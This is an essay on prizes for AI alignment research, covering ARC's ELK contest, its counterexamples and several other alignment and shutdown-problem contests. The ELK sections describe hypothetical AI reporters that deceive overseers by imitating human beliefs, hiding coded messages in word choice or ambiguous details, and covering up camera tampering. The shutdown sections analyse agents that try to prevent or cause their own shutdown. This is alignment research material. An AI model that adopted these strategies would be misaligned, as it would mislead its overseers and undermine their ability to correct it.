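A sponsor can avoid much of this by offering the prize for one precise question within the larger problem. The computational no-coincidence conjecture of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks like a good candidate because it is short, formal and closely connected to ARC's plans. A sponsor could offer $1 million to anyone who settles whether a fast checker can accept every surprising circuit when given a suitable hint, yet reject 99% of random circuits no matter what hint it gets.

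ARC doubts that anyone could prove the conjecture even if it is true, and a refutation looks almost as unlikely. ARC points out that if the checker had to be right about every circuit, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever a puzzle of a certain broad kind has no solution, a short proof can show that it has none. ARC's version is weaker, so it would be true if NP = coNP were true and surprising circuits were as rare as they seem. Refuting it would therefore mean showing either that surprising circuits are common or that NP and coNP differ. Showing that NP and coNP differ would also settle P versus NP, a Millennium Prize Problem, so the sponsor would be offering $1 million for something at least as hard as a problem that already carries that reward.

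ARC's argument that the circuits are surprising also treats a random reversible circuit as if it shuffled its inputs completely at random. *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (2026) says it is still wide open whether an efficient observer could tell the difference, because a proof that none could would also show that P and NP differ.

The only realistic thing to pay for is a candidate checker, and a computer can test only half of what the checker has to do. If the checker is too lenient, critics can generate random circuits and produce hints that make it accept more than 1% of them. If it is too strict, there is some surprising circuit for which no hint works. Critics who find such a circuit can report that many hints failed, but they usually can't show that no hint works. Someone would have to decide when the checker had gone unrefuted long enough to win the prize.

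A proof of the conjecture might also deserve the prize without being useful, because nothing in the conjecture requires the hint to explain anything. ARC admits this, and thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than to be false for an unsatisfying reason. It had already abandoned two earlier versions, and says it would revise this one too if somebody found a trick that made it trivial. A research group can sensibly do that, but a sponsor who has made a binding promise can't change the terms after someone submits the trick.

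Formal statements can also be refuted quickly. In 2026 a paper at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, proposed a hypothesis about how efficiently one can write certain polynomials in terms of simple constraints. Jin (2026) refuted it the same year in *Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis for the AND Code is False*, using a core idea from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Quick refutations are good for science and may be worth a prize, but a sponsor who sets the amount expecting the problem to take experts years could end up paying it to someone who solves the problem in an afternoon with a chatbot.

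A sponsor that pays only for answers to precise questions leaves out the parts of the problem that nobody has made precise. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a hoped-for tool that would detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, which could expose models that only pretend to be aligned. But nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture, and its author admits being unable even to begin explaining how the tool would work. Nobody could therefore write the rules of a prize for it, although it might be worth far more to the sponsor than a theorem about circuits.

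### Paying for partial progress

A sponsor that can't specify the solution in advance can still pay for partial progress. Wildeford recommends milestone prizes and many smaller awards for good attempts, which reduce the risk to entrants and show them early whether they have understood what the sponsor wants. Delaney would give intermediate prizes for partial results and promising failures, provided the winners share their findings. This would reduce secrecy and duplicated work among rival teams.

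Smaller prizes also attract fewer cheats. If the sponsor divides $2.5 million into 125 prizes of $20,000, a worthless entry that costs $100 to produce needs a one in 200 chance of winning to be worth submitting, compared with one in 25,000 for a single prize. But the judges then have to choose 125 winners instead of one, and each choice is subjective.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows how hard those opinions can be to form. It proves that, given a plausible extra assumption, ARC's conjecture implies a much stronger version of itself. If the conjecture is true, researchers get a better checker, and if it is false, they can refute it by refuting the stronger version, which should be easier. But the proof brings nobody closer to knowing whether the conjecture is true. One judge could reasonably value the result at $50,000 and another at $500. ARC's two abandoned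 versions of the conjecture are even harder to price, because they failed but finding out why led to the present one.

Judging many small results also takes a lot of time. Erich Grunewald, commenting on Wildeford's notes, guessed that the 143 entries to a 2022 essay prize for new charitable causes took about 27 hours each to write and 1.4 hours each to judge. By his estimate, the total was around two years of full-time work, and the entrants did about 95% of it. If AI cuts the writing to an hour per entry, judging will take longer than writing, which removes the main reason for accepting many entries, that other people do most of the work.

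Milestones are most useful when somebody knows which steps lead to a solution. ARC says that a fully understood toy example of hidden structure in a simple computation would be a huge win for its research, and that continued failure to find one would be a bad sign. If a sponsor offered a prize for such an example and let ARC judge it, the sponsor would be relying on ARC's opinion of both the goal and the result, almost as it would if it gave ARC a grant.

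### A billion dollars for solving alignment

Some people would skip the milestones and offer an enormous sum for the whole solution. The sponsor would pay only if somebody solved alignment, and a solution would be cheap even at $1 billion. The winner might be someone no grant-maker has heard of. A famous prize also attracts effort through prestige, and Delaney imagines prominent people lending their names to it. He adds that AI company employees could fund a prize with independent judges, and that researchers would worry less about accepting it than about taking the money directly.

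Delaney also argues that donors whose investments are growing quickly should prefer to pay later, and that this could more than double what their money buys. A reader of his essay replied that this works only if the donor expects higher returns than the researchers do. If everyone can double their money in a year, £2 million next year is worth no more to a researcher than £1 million today. The reply is correct, but a donor who owns shares in a fast-growing private AI company may well have investment opportunities that an academic does not.

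In a quick 2022 study, the research group Rethink Priorities roughly estimated how much work a giant alignment prize would attract. It started with a guess that people had spent a million hours on P versus NP, multiplied that by seven to cover all the Millennium Problems, and assumed that an alignment prize would be a fortieth as attractive. That gives 175,000 hours, or nearly 90 years of full-time work. A $1 billion prize would then cost about $5,700 an hour, and a $100 million prize that attracted as many people would cost about $570. At the $500,000 a year assumed earlier for Resolution's researchers, a grant costs about $250 an hour.

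The comparison is unfair to the prize because the sponsor pays only if somebody wins, but it is also generous because the Millennium Problems draw on the prestige of an old field. The study's author later doubted that they were a good baseline. The hours might also come from people who already work on alignment, in which case the prize would add little. A more basic obstacle, according to the study, was that nobody had a question worth a billion dollars to put to entrants.

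The usual answer is to let experts decide whether alignment is solved. *Convincing All Capability Researchers* proposes paying a thousand leading AI researchers $1 million each to work on alignment for three months, with another $100 million for a solution that alignment researchers "can't shoot down". Its main aim is to show sceptics how hard the problem is, so it expects most of the researchers to fail. One reader predicted that they would instead come back with a thousand reasons for thinking they had succeeded. Another described a stalemate in which the judges can't prove that a proposal would fail and the entrant can't prove that it would work, because the AI system in question does not exist yet. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known alignment researchers, could not agree on whether one of Christiano's proposals was even promising.

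Delaney suggests a diverse panel whose members must all be highly confident. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five judges has a 10% chance of falling for a clever but worthless proposal and a 70% chance of recognising a real solution. If they judge independently and must be unanimous, the worthless proposal passes once in 100,000 times. With a $1 billion prize, that chance is still worth $10,000 on average, far more than the $100 someone might have spent on the proposal. The real solution has only a 17% chance of passing. Adding judges would lower both chances. In practice, judges share assumptions and talk to each other, so five of them offer less protection than five independent opinions would.

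Rethink Priorities thought outsiders would not devote years to a prize that depended on five alignment researchers liking their answer. It recommended questions closer to engineering, where people can see whether something worked, and advised against "an enormous philosophy/theory prize". It also reported the view that several $10 million contests for different kinds of researcher would do better than one $100 million contest. Delaney also concludes against a single grand prize, because he expects alignment to improve in many small steps with no obvious point at which someone has solved it.

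To make the jury fair, one reader of *Convincing All Capability Researchers* suggested that the judges be available before and during the three months to discuss possible directions and say what they would count as progress. This would reduce misunderstandings and make it harder for the judges to refuse an entry they had encouraged. But if judges advise researchers from the start, and each researcher has already received $1 million for the work, the judges are doing much the same job as a grant-maker.

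## What did ARC's prize for eliciting latent knowledge pay for?

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows even when people can't check. Nobody knew how to solve the problem, and ARC avoided having to specify a solution by paying for attempts that did not have to succeed. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with a story about a diamond.

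### A camera that can be fooled

In a hypothetical example, an AI system operates the defences of a vault that holds a diamond. The defences are too complicated for a person to work. The system's predictor takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system looks for actions whose results they would rate highly.

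The footage can look good even if the diamond is gone, because some sequence of actions might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show a false picture. If the predictor correctly forecasts a picture of a diamond because someone is going to tamper with the camera, its calculations must somehow represent the tampering. This is latent knowledge because it is in the model but does not appear on screen.

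An obvious approach is to train a second output, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on simple cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in hard ones. But two different reporters would do equally well in training: a "direct translator", which answers from the predictor's latent knowledge, and a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when tampering fools people, which is when an honest answer matters most. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator even scores better, because it copies the mistakes.

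To make this precise, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables with arrows showing which variables depend on which. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and sets the person's variable to match. The human simulator ignores the points and infers the diamond's location from the footage and actions, as a person would. Direct translation is easy in this example, but it could be extremely complicated if the predictor's variables don't correspond to familiar concepts.

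### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues study the problem by playing a game. A builder proposes a way of training the reporter, and a breaker describes a situation in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. The builder can argue that the situation is impossible or propose another method. The situation can be very unlikely, but it must be consistent and physically possible. The reporter's answer must also be clearly wrong, and the model must understand the question and know that the answer is wrong.

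In one round, the builder asks a person to operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then supply the training answers. A reporter that imitates the watchers would now make mistakes in training. The breaker responds with a reporter that reasons like a person but more thoroughly, checking for every trick the operator could have thought of. It makes no mistakes in training but still misses tampering that depends on physics nobody understands. The builder then gives people AI assistants to teach them the physics. The breaker replies that training those assistants might take far more computation than training the predictor, in which case people's understanding would fall behind the predictor's.

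ARC focuses on the worst case because it fears that methods that work on today's systems will fail once systems can outsmart people. The game also gives quick feedback, since one counterexample is enough to reject an idea. But this standard rules out strategies that would probably work in practice along with those that almost certainly wouldn't.

### A bar that did not require a solution

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* set payment terms based on the game. ARC promised at least $5,000 for any proposal that handled every counterexample ARC had already described, so that the breaker would need a new assumption to defeat the proposal. It offered $50,000 for a proposal it had not considered, if the proposal seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. It offered amounts in between for promising ideas it already knew, new counterexamples, and anything else that clarified the problem.

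ARC listed nine properties of a hypothetical world in which ELK seems especially hard, to show entrants what they had to handle. One is that the human simulator can be far simpler and faster to run than the direct translator. Entrants could check their ideas against the list before submitting them, and the judges could ask whether a known counterexample defeated an entry, a narrower question than whether the entry was good. The terms still left a lot to ARC's judgement. ARC decided what counted as new, and warned that the rules were not fully precise and that prizes were at its discretion. To reduce misunderstandings, it offered, if it had time, to read rough outlines and tell people whether they were on track.

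ARC also gave prizes totalling $11,000 to David Dalrymple, Ramana Kumar, John Maxwell and Yonadav Shavit for proposals they had already made. New entrants had to handle the counterexamples that defeated those proposals. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* identifies two hopes behind such early ideas. One was that extra sensors or experiments would reveal tampering, and the other was that hidden tampering would resemble visible tampering. ARC's counterexamples therefore include worlds where no later action reveals anything wrong, and worlds where hidden tampering does not resemble visible tampering in any way people could recognise.

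Prizes could become harder to win during the contest. If several people sent in similar ideas, ARC could publish the idea with credit and a counterexample, which later entrants then had to address. This kept ARC from paying repeatedly for the same idea, but someone who worked slowly might miss out. Entrants were not competing for a fixed sum, however, so they had less reason to hide their ideas than rivals for a single prize would.

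### What ARC received

ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. The total of $274,000 comes to about $1,400 per proposal. The full prizes averaged $7,800, and ARC gave one for every six proposals. About 28% of proposals received some kind of award. The total probably excludes the retroactive prizes, because two of them were for amounts that do not appear in the final results.

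Early entrants earned more per proposal. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports $70,000 in awards for 30 proposals sent before 14 January, or about $2,300 each. The remaining 167 proposals earned about $1,200 each. The bar for winning rose during the contest, which may be one reason, and the most capable people may have entered first. ARC also admits that its standards were slightly inconsistent between the two halves of the contest.

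The most popular winning idea grew out of a simpler one, which was to reward a reporter for giving more varied answers. This might favour a direct translator over a human simulator, because a direct translator gives different answers about two worlds that look the same on camera, while a human simulator gives the same answers about both. But a dishonest reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and pick any story that fits the footage. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best versions of the simpler idea received only an honourable mention.

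A better version rewards the reporter when its answers help a second AI system guess the predictor's internal state. ARC replied that a dishonest reporter could hide messages in its choice of words. ARC thought this was nearly always possible, so proposals that ignored the problem also got just $1,000.

Other entrants tried to close those channels, for example by allowing only short answers and requiring them to be consistent with each other. To defeat these proposals, ARC imagined a reporter that gives consistent answers but hides its message in details that the footage leaves open, such as what happens on the dark side of the moon. ARC was not sure that a reporter could generally do this efficiently. It regarded the counterexample as a substantial new assumption and awarded these proposals full prizes. Whether a proposal won $1,000 or at least $5,000 therefore depended on how much ARC thought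 it had to add to its assumptions to defeat it.

Sam Marks, who won $20,000, proposed penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly. Suppose a robber blocks the camera with a screen showing a film of the diamond, and puts the screen up faster on each attempt. On the first nine attempts the camera catches the screen going up, but on the tenth it goes up between two frames. The world has hardly changed, so a direct translator gives nearly the same answers as before. A human simulator switches from reporting that the diamond is gone to reporting that it is safe. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Adding "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so the direct translator's honest answers could be the ones that jump.

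The other families of winning proposals met similar objections.

| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | ARC's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise a reporter that uses many parts of the predictor | Honest answers might need only a few of the predictor's intermediate results | It sometimes takes fewer parts to work out what people will believe than to work out what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The compressed version might contain enough to answer questions but not enough to predict people's beliefs | The best way to compress the state might be to simulate people and keep only their conclusions |
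| Change the predictor's state until the reporter gives a different answer, then check whether its other answers remain plausible | Only honest answers should have sensible consequences throughout the predictor's model | The reporter could treat a small change as a coded instruction and describe what people would expect to follow |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually more capable predictors | Staying honest might take a smaller change than starting to imitate people | A predictor might acquire a completely new way of predicting, which is harder to translate than to cover up by imitating people |

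### Ideas, training and recruits

The contest was a disappointing way to buy new ideas. ARC was pleased with the quality of the entries and found some new tricks and counterexamples, but most proposals explored approaches it had already considered. It said it had underestimated how much the entries would converge. Nobody won more than $20,000, though the top prize was $50,000. In the earlier illustration, 45 attempts at a theorem were worth funding only because they were independent. ELK entrants had all read the same long report, with the same examples of good moves, and a few families of ideas covered about 90% of their submissions, so the submissions were likely to fail together.

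But the terms said that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, and that ARC was not looking only for ideas new to it. The contest did better by that standard. Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board and had almost no formal technical education, spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have won $15,000 if he had been eligible. He was not excited about them as progress on alignment, but felt that he now understood the report well enough to find flaws in it. In a comment on ARC's first-round results, an entrant who won nothing described going down blind alleys but learning some basics of machine learning.

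If a typical proposal took 20 hours, entrants worked about 3,900 hours, or roughly two years full-time, and ARC paid them about $70 an hour. That is far less than the $250 an hour assumed earlier for one of Resolution's researchers. But the prize money bought less research than this comparison suggests, because entrants spent much of their time learning the problem. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Karnofsky warned that most people would spend over half their time trying to understand the rules.

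The contest also took up the time of the people best able to work on ELK. ARC then consisted of two researchers, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. Grunewald guessed that judging the 2022 charity essay prize took 1.4 hours per entry. At that rate, one person would have needed about seven weeks to judge the 197 ELK proposals. These probably took longer per entry, because the judge often had to invent a counterexample. At three hours each, the work would have taken 15 weeks and cost nearly $150,000 at $250 an hour, more than half of what ARC paid out in awards. ARC also answered questions from entrants. It acknowledged making many fuzzy judgement calls and no doubt plenty of mistakes, and said it did not have time to correct them.

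ARC may have been willing to spend that time because it was recruiting. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, the contest existed "mostly to find potential researcher hires", and ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out for lack of experience. The game was a useful work sample. Someone at ARC suggested at the time that a person with a technical background who produced a decent proposal in about 30 hours might be a good fit for alignment research. An employer or grant-maker usually has to guess fit from a CV, which is the adverse selection problem prizes are supposed to reduce.

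One winner, Jacob Hilton, did end up at ARC. He won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 with Holly Mandel for another. He has a doctorate in set theory and had worked at OpenAI on learning from human feedback, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*, a profile by a training programme for alignment researchers. He later became ARC's executive director, and ARC's *Full-time researchers* now lists him as one of its five researchers. But ARC might well have found him without a contest, because Christiano had also worked at OpenAI, where he led a team on aligning language models.

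Marks is a better example of somebody entering the field. He completed a doctorate in pure mathematics in 2023 and then worked on the inner workings of language models (Harvard's *Samuel Marks*). He took part in MATS's first full-scale programme in summer 2022, a few months after winning, and MATS's *Sam Marks* reports that he now leads a safety research team at Anthropic. One of the team's problems, which is close to ELK, is how to detect lying when a model's answers alone do not reveal it (MATS's *Samuel Marks*). He may have been planning to move into alignment anyway, since people who enter such contests are already curious about the field. Other winners, including Victoria Krakovna and Abram Demski, were already established alignment researchers.

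Some of the prize's influence did not depend on winning. One participant recalled weekend retreats about ELK and a friend who came to Berkeley to work on the problem and later did alignment research at Anthropic. The participant also suspected that so much attention to one problem had reduced independent thinking, which fits with how similar the proposals were.

### Who deserves the money?

Dalrymple told ARC that he would have been about half as likely to come up with his idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He therefore suggested giving Viteri a quarter of his retroactive prize, and believed that ARC had done so (comments on ARC's first-round results). A quarter of a $5,000 prize is $1,250.

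He got the figure from the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint gain by averaging what each person adds across every possible order of joining. Viteri's comment adds nothing if it comes first. If it comes second, it raises the value of Dalrymple's work from half to the full amount, so its average contribution is a quarter. The calculation depends on an estimate of how much the comment helped, which only Dalrymple could supply, and he had a financial reason to keep quiet. Viteri later won $10,000 for his own proposal.

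### Could the same contest work now?

In 2026, when it announced a contest on estimating the output of neural networks, the Alignment Research Center said its earlier prizes had "either been more pedagogical or less central to our agenda". ELK was the focus of ARC's research in 2022, so its prize was presumably one of the more pedagogical ones. That description is fair, because the contest mainly produced people who understood the problem.

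Language models would make ARC's prize hard to repeat. In 2022, a decent proposal was evidence that somebody had spent many hours learning about ELK. If an AI system can now produce a plausible proposal for $100, a 2% chance of winning $5,000 is enough to make entering worthwhile, and about 16% of proposals won a full prize in 2022. ARC would probably receive many more proposals from people who had learned much less about ELK. A sponsor who wanted to teach or recruit could still use the builder and breaker game, but would do better to play it with candidates in person.

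### Where work on ELK stands

Christiano and colleagues had been optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards a solution or understand clearly why the problem was hard. All the main families of proposals in the contest had counterexamples, and the worst-case problem remains unsolved. Later in 2022 ARC published *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, about how to reason soundly when one treats quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection. ARC then considered this open problem central to ELK. It now works on predicting a neural network's behaviour from its internals, which it studies in *AlgZoo* using models with fewer than 1,500 parameters.

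Other researchers have studied ELK experimentally. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, took it up in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, and *Split Personality Training* (2026) reviews several methods that followed. Some researchers recovered correct answers from a model's internal activity even when the model's stated answers were wrong. Others trained a separate model to interpret that activity. *Split Personality Training* instead trains a second personality within the model to report on what it knows.

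*MechELK* (2026) reports that its tools identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was incorrect or evasive. This could help catch dishonest models, but it does not meet ARC's standard, under which one conceivable failure is enough to reject a method. To calculate such a percentage, researchers also need some way to tell what the model knows, and ELK is hardest when they lack one.

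Some recent methods resemble ideas from the contest. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under varying levels of oversight, in the hope that it will later behave as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. Several entrants in 2022 had proposed training a reporter on answers from a series of increasingly careful judges, each labelled with its place in the series, and then asking for the answer of a judge far beyond the last one. ARC objected that the reporter might learn how the training answers were produced. Given the label of a judge that could never have existed, it might treat the label as an accident and answer badly. Experiments can show how often this happens in current models, but not whether it would happen in a much more capable one.

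## What have essay and open-problem contests in alignment produced?

ARC could check each ELK proposal against a list of counterexamples it had already written. Four other alignment contests, held between 2017 and 2023, had no such list. Three of them paid about $350,000 in total. The fourth offered $50,000 and seems never to have announced a winner.

The AI Alignment Prize had the loosest terms. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran it with money from Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC. They wanted publicly posted "technical, philosophical and strategic ideas" (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018, *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*).

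AI Alignment Awards ran contests on two problems, goal misgeneralization and the shutdown problem. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an AI system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The shutdown problem is how to make sure a powerful system lets people switch it off. In *Announcing AI Alignment Awards*, the organizers offered up to $100,000 for a short essay on either problem, but warned that most prizes would be between $1,000 and $20,000. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave $75,000 towards the shutdown contest.

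ALTER, an organisation in Israel, offered its prize only for work on Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a mathematical theory of agents that learn, including agents that learn what people value. *Closed prize and fast track to alignment research at ALTER* required either a difficult new theorem or an unexpected new definition with many natural properties.

In its AI Worldviews Contest, Open Philanthropy asked for arguments that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Much of that is forecasting, but some winning essays dealt with alignment questions, such as whether training an AI to imitate people is safe.

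| | AI Alignment Prize, 2017–18 | AI Alignment Awards, 2022–23 | ALTER's prize, 2023 | AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Any idea for alignment | Goal misgeneralization or the shutdown problem | A theorem or definition for one agenda | What should change the funder's views on AI? |
| Money | $60,000 awarded | About $66,000 awarded | $50,000 offered | $225,000 awarded |
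| Judges | The organisers | Alignment researchers, including Nate Soares, John Wentworth and Richard Ngo | Kosoy and three other researchers | A panel |
| Entries | About 100 posts and papers in four rounds | 118 short essays, some with long attachments | Number not announced | 135 essays |
| Winners | 17 awards | 7 prizes, plus honourable mentions of $1,000 | None announced | 6 prizes |
| Later use | A paper on misleading targets; the agenda that ALTER's prize supported | Later papers on shutdown | No winning work to use | A revised version of one essay, with a new co-author |

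### Fewer entries and familiar winners

The four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize drew about 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, according to LessWrong's *2017 2019 AI alignment prize*. Interest clearly fell, although the counts are not quite comparable because the organisers limited each person to one entry in the last round.

The first round paid $15,000 for about 40 entries, and the last paid $20,000 for ten, so entries fell even though the average payout per entry rose from about $375 to $2,000. This is odd if people enter whenever their expected winnings are worth the effort. One commenter on *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* argued that the number of entries should have stabilised, since fewer rivals meant a better chance of winning.

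The average was misleading because the same people kept winning. Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy each won in three rounds and Alexander Turner in two. The three researchers' awards, including one that Garrabrant shared with Abram Demski, came to $38,000 of the $60,000. One participant recalled that by the second round the winning entries already looked more polished than anything the participant could realistically hope to produce. Another commenter suspected that people did not want to compete with professional researchers who already had funding.

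Slepnev thought novelty had drawn many of the early entrants and that the prize offered too little money and prestige to keep them. He doubted anyone would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, and expected a prize ten times as large to attract mostly bad entries. He proposed ending the contest, partly because he did not enjoy running a project that wasn't growing.

### Two answers to the shutdown problem

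The largest award from AI Alignment Awards, $16,000, went to the philosopher Elliott Thornley. He wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His abstract in *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* describes two theorems, which roughly imply that the more useful an agent is, the more situations there are in which it will try to control the button. The theorems hold only for agents that meet certain conditions, so an agent that leaves the button alone must violate at least one condition. Researchers can therefore look for a condition that an agent could safely violate.

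Thornley chose completeness, which requires an agent comparing two options to prefer one or be exactly indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever pays a dollar more. But a person torn between a career in law and one in music may still be torn after the law firm adds a dollar. Thornley calls a lack of preference that persists in this way a preferential gap. He proposed training agents to have such a gap between any two courses of events in which someone presses the button at different times.

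Suppose an agent earns $5 if its shutdown button is pressed early and $9 if it is pressed late, and can pay $1 to make a late press more likely. An ordinary agent that wants money will pay if this raises the chance of a late press by more than 25 percentage points. An agent with a preferential gap does not prefer $8 with a late press to $5 with an early one, so it has no reason to pay for a delay, and paying would leave it a dollar poorer whenever the button is pressed. It still prefers more money to less for any given shutdown time, so it remains useful. Thornley added principles for choosing between gambles and argued that agents following them would neither avoid shutdown nor seek it. He admitted that his training method was speculative and that an agent might lose its gaps as it became more capable.

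Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for a smaller, easily checked result about two conditions that a designer might want an agent to satisfy. "Sane pure bets" requires the agent to prefer the action with the higher expected utility when two actions make shutdown equally likely. "Weak indifference" requires it to prefer an action that does better both if shutdown happens and if it does not, regardless of how likely each action makes shutdown. Snyder proved that any agent that always satisfies both must have circular preferences. The invented figures below give an example.

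| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility if shutdown happens | Utility if it does not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| B | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| C | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |

Weak indifference requires the agent to prefer A to B and C to D, because A and C do better in both cases. B and C make shutdown equally likely, so sane pure bets requires the agent to prefer B to C, and D to A for the same reason. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. Soares, who judged the entry, expected it to be useful for analysing proposals, since every proposal must violate one of the conditions.

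### What happened to the winning work

Thornley developed his theorems in later work from 2024. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the six assumptions he used, which include transitive preferences and planning by reasoning backwards from the end. Under these assumptions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown if it expects to do more good by staying on, and will try to cause it if it expects to do better by being shut down. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) divides the shutdown problem into nearly the same three parts and also favours incomplete preferences, though the similarity does not prove that Thornley influenced it.

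The contest probably deserves only part of the credit. Two theorems and a training method are far more than a 500-word essay requires, so Thornley may have been working on the problem already.

Ryan Carey, an earlier winner, also stayed with the subject. He won $2,500 for a 2018 post about corrigibility, an AI system's openness to correction. Five years later, he announced in a comment on Akash's *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023) that he was about to present *Human Control* (2023) at a conference. The paper models an AI system whose first decision can influence a person's instruction and whose second determines whether it shuts down. The system solves the problem if the person's expected utility is not negative. Carey explains in his comment that corrigibility is not quite enough to guarantee safety.

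Garrabrant's winning 2018 post had a quicker effect. It classified the ways pursuing a measurable target can fail to achieve the real goal, and within months he and another researcher turned it into a more formal paper.

### Would they have done the work anyway?

The second round of the AI Alignment Prize gave $5,000 to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a paper on possible sources of misalignment. A reader of the announcement (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018) saw no point in rewarding the 67-page paper, which was already under way, if the prize was meant to produce research that would not otherwise have happened.

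The prize's funder replied that his long-term goal was a world where people doing good alignment work have plenty of money. Refusing to pay for work already under way would save him some money but do little for that goal. It would also encourage every winner to claim that the prize had made a difference, which would make its effect harder to measure. Others agreed that the organisers should simply reward useful work, partly because a prize brings prestige to the field only if people trust it to pick the best work.

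By the last round, more readers had come to agree with the objection. One reader had stopped thinking about entering and said the prize had become money for the best alignment work of the past few months, mostly by people who would have done it anyway.

Another commenter thought it was too soon to judge. They argued that if a few people produce most of the valuable research, the first awards will go to established researchers. Talented outsiders need time to notice that the prizes are continuing, learn the field and produce something worth submitting, which could take more than a year. The commenter agreed that the early awards, taken alone, wasted money, but wanted sponsors to promise several rounds in advance so that people would start six-month projects.

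The AI Alignment Prize never tested a long, guaranteed series of awards. It ran for 14 months, and the organisers announced each new round only after judging the last, so falling participation is weak evidence against such a series. Another commenter thought prizes might need to offer people a living, which this one did not. Even Garrabrant's three awards, including one he shared, totalled only $16,500.

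Some winners said the prize had changed what they did. Garrabrant's post had sat in a drafts folder for months, about 20% written. He thought he probably would not have finished it without the prize, and that finishing it had led him to write his later posts. Kosoy usually avoided publishing anything without substantial theorems, and would otherwise have written her essay on the learning-theoretic agenda much later, if at all. Turner, then a student doing unrelated research, developed his first winning idea in his spare time, working five to ten hours a week. But he also used it for a job application and a statistics project, so he had other reasons to do the work.

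Small prizes may be acceptable even if most of the winning work would have been done without them. The 17 awards averaged about $3,500. If only a quarter of the winning entries depended on the prize, each of those entries cost about $14,000, or 56 hours of work at the $250 an hour assumed earlier for Resolution's researchers. On the same assumption, the Worldviews Contest paid $150,000, or 600 hours of work, for each winning essay that depended on the prize.

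A sponsor could get better evidence by asking entrants, before announcing the winners, how much of the work they had done before hearing of the contest and how they would otherwise have spent their time. Turner suggested surveying applicants because his own experience might not be typical. Entrants' answers might be biased, but the survey would include losers, whom the testimony mostly leaves out. To test the argument for patience, a sponsor would have to guarantee awards for perhaps three years and count how many newcomers produced good work in the second and third. It could also randomly choose which of several similar topics get prizes, then compare how much research each topic attracted. None of the four contests seems to have produced such evidence. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons of the AI Alignment Prize, but a reader who later looked for the write-up could not find it.

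### Do insider judges put researchers off?

When AI Alignment Awards named Soares, Wentworth, Ngo and Lauro Langosco as judges, a commenter called Jan checked their publications and found that they seemed to have one first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference between them. He thought the judges were probably well qualified, but feared outsiders would conclude that the alignment community had hundreds of thousands of dollars and could not find one senior researcher to take its ideas seriously. Sam Bowman, who was helping with another contest, agreed. He expected the judging to be fair, but thought that large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small community would look "pretty fishy" to established researchers. He thought the damage to the field's reputation might cancel out much of the benefit of any good entries.

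The organisers replied that they had chosen judges who had thought hard about these particular problems. Langosco was first author of the first paper on goal misgeneralization, and Soares was first author of a foundational paper on corrigibility. The organisers were mainly trying to reach newcomers, not established researchers. They agreed that precise criteria and a more diverse panel would be better, all else equal, but said that many core problems "have not been sufficiently well-operationalized" for precise grading.

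This answers the question of criteria well. *Progress and Prizes in AI Alignment*, a forum post asking why there was no XPrize for AI safety, had described the same difficulty. An XPrize can ask for a spaceship that carries three people to 100 kilometres and flies again within two weeks, but nobody could write an equally clear test for alignment. ARC's abandoned versions of its circuit conjecture also show that a precise statement can easily fail to capture the intended idea.

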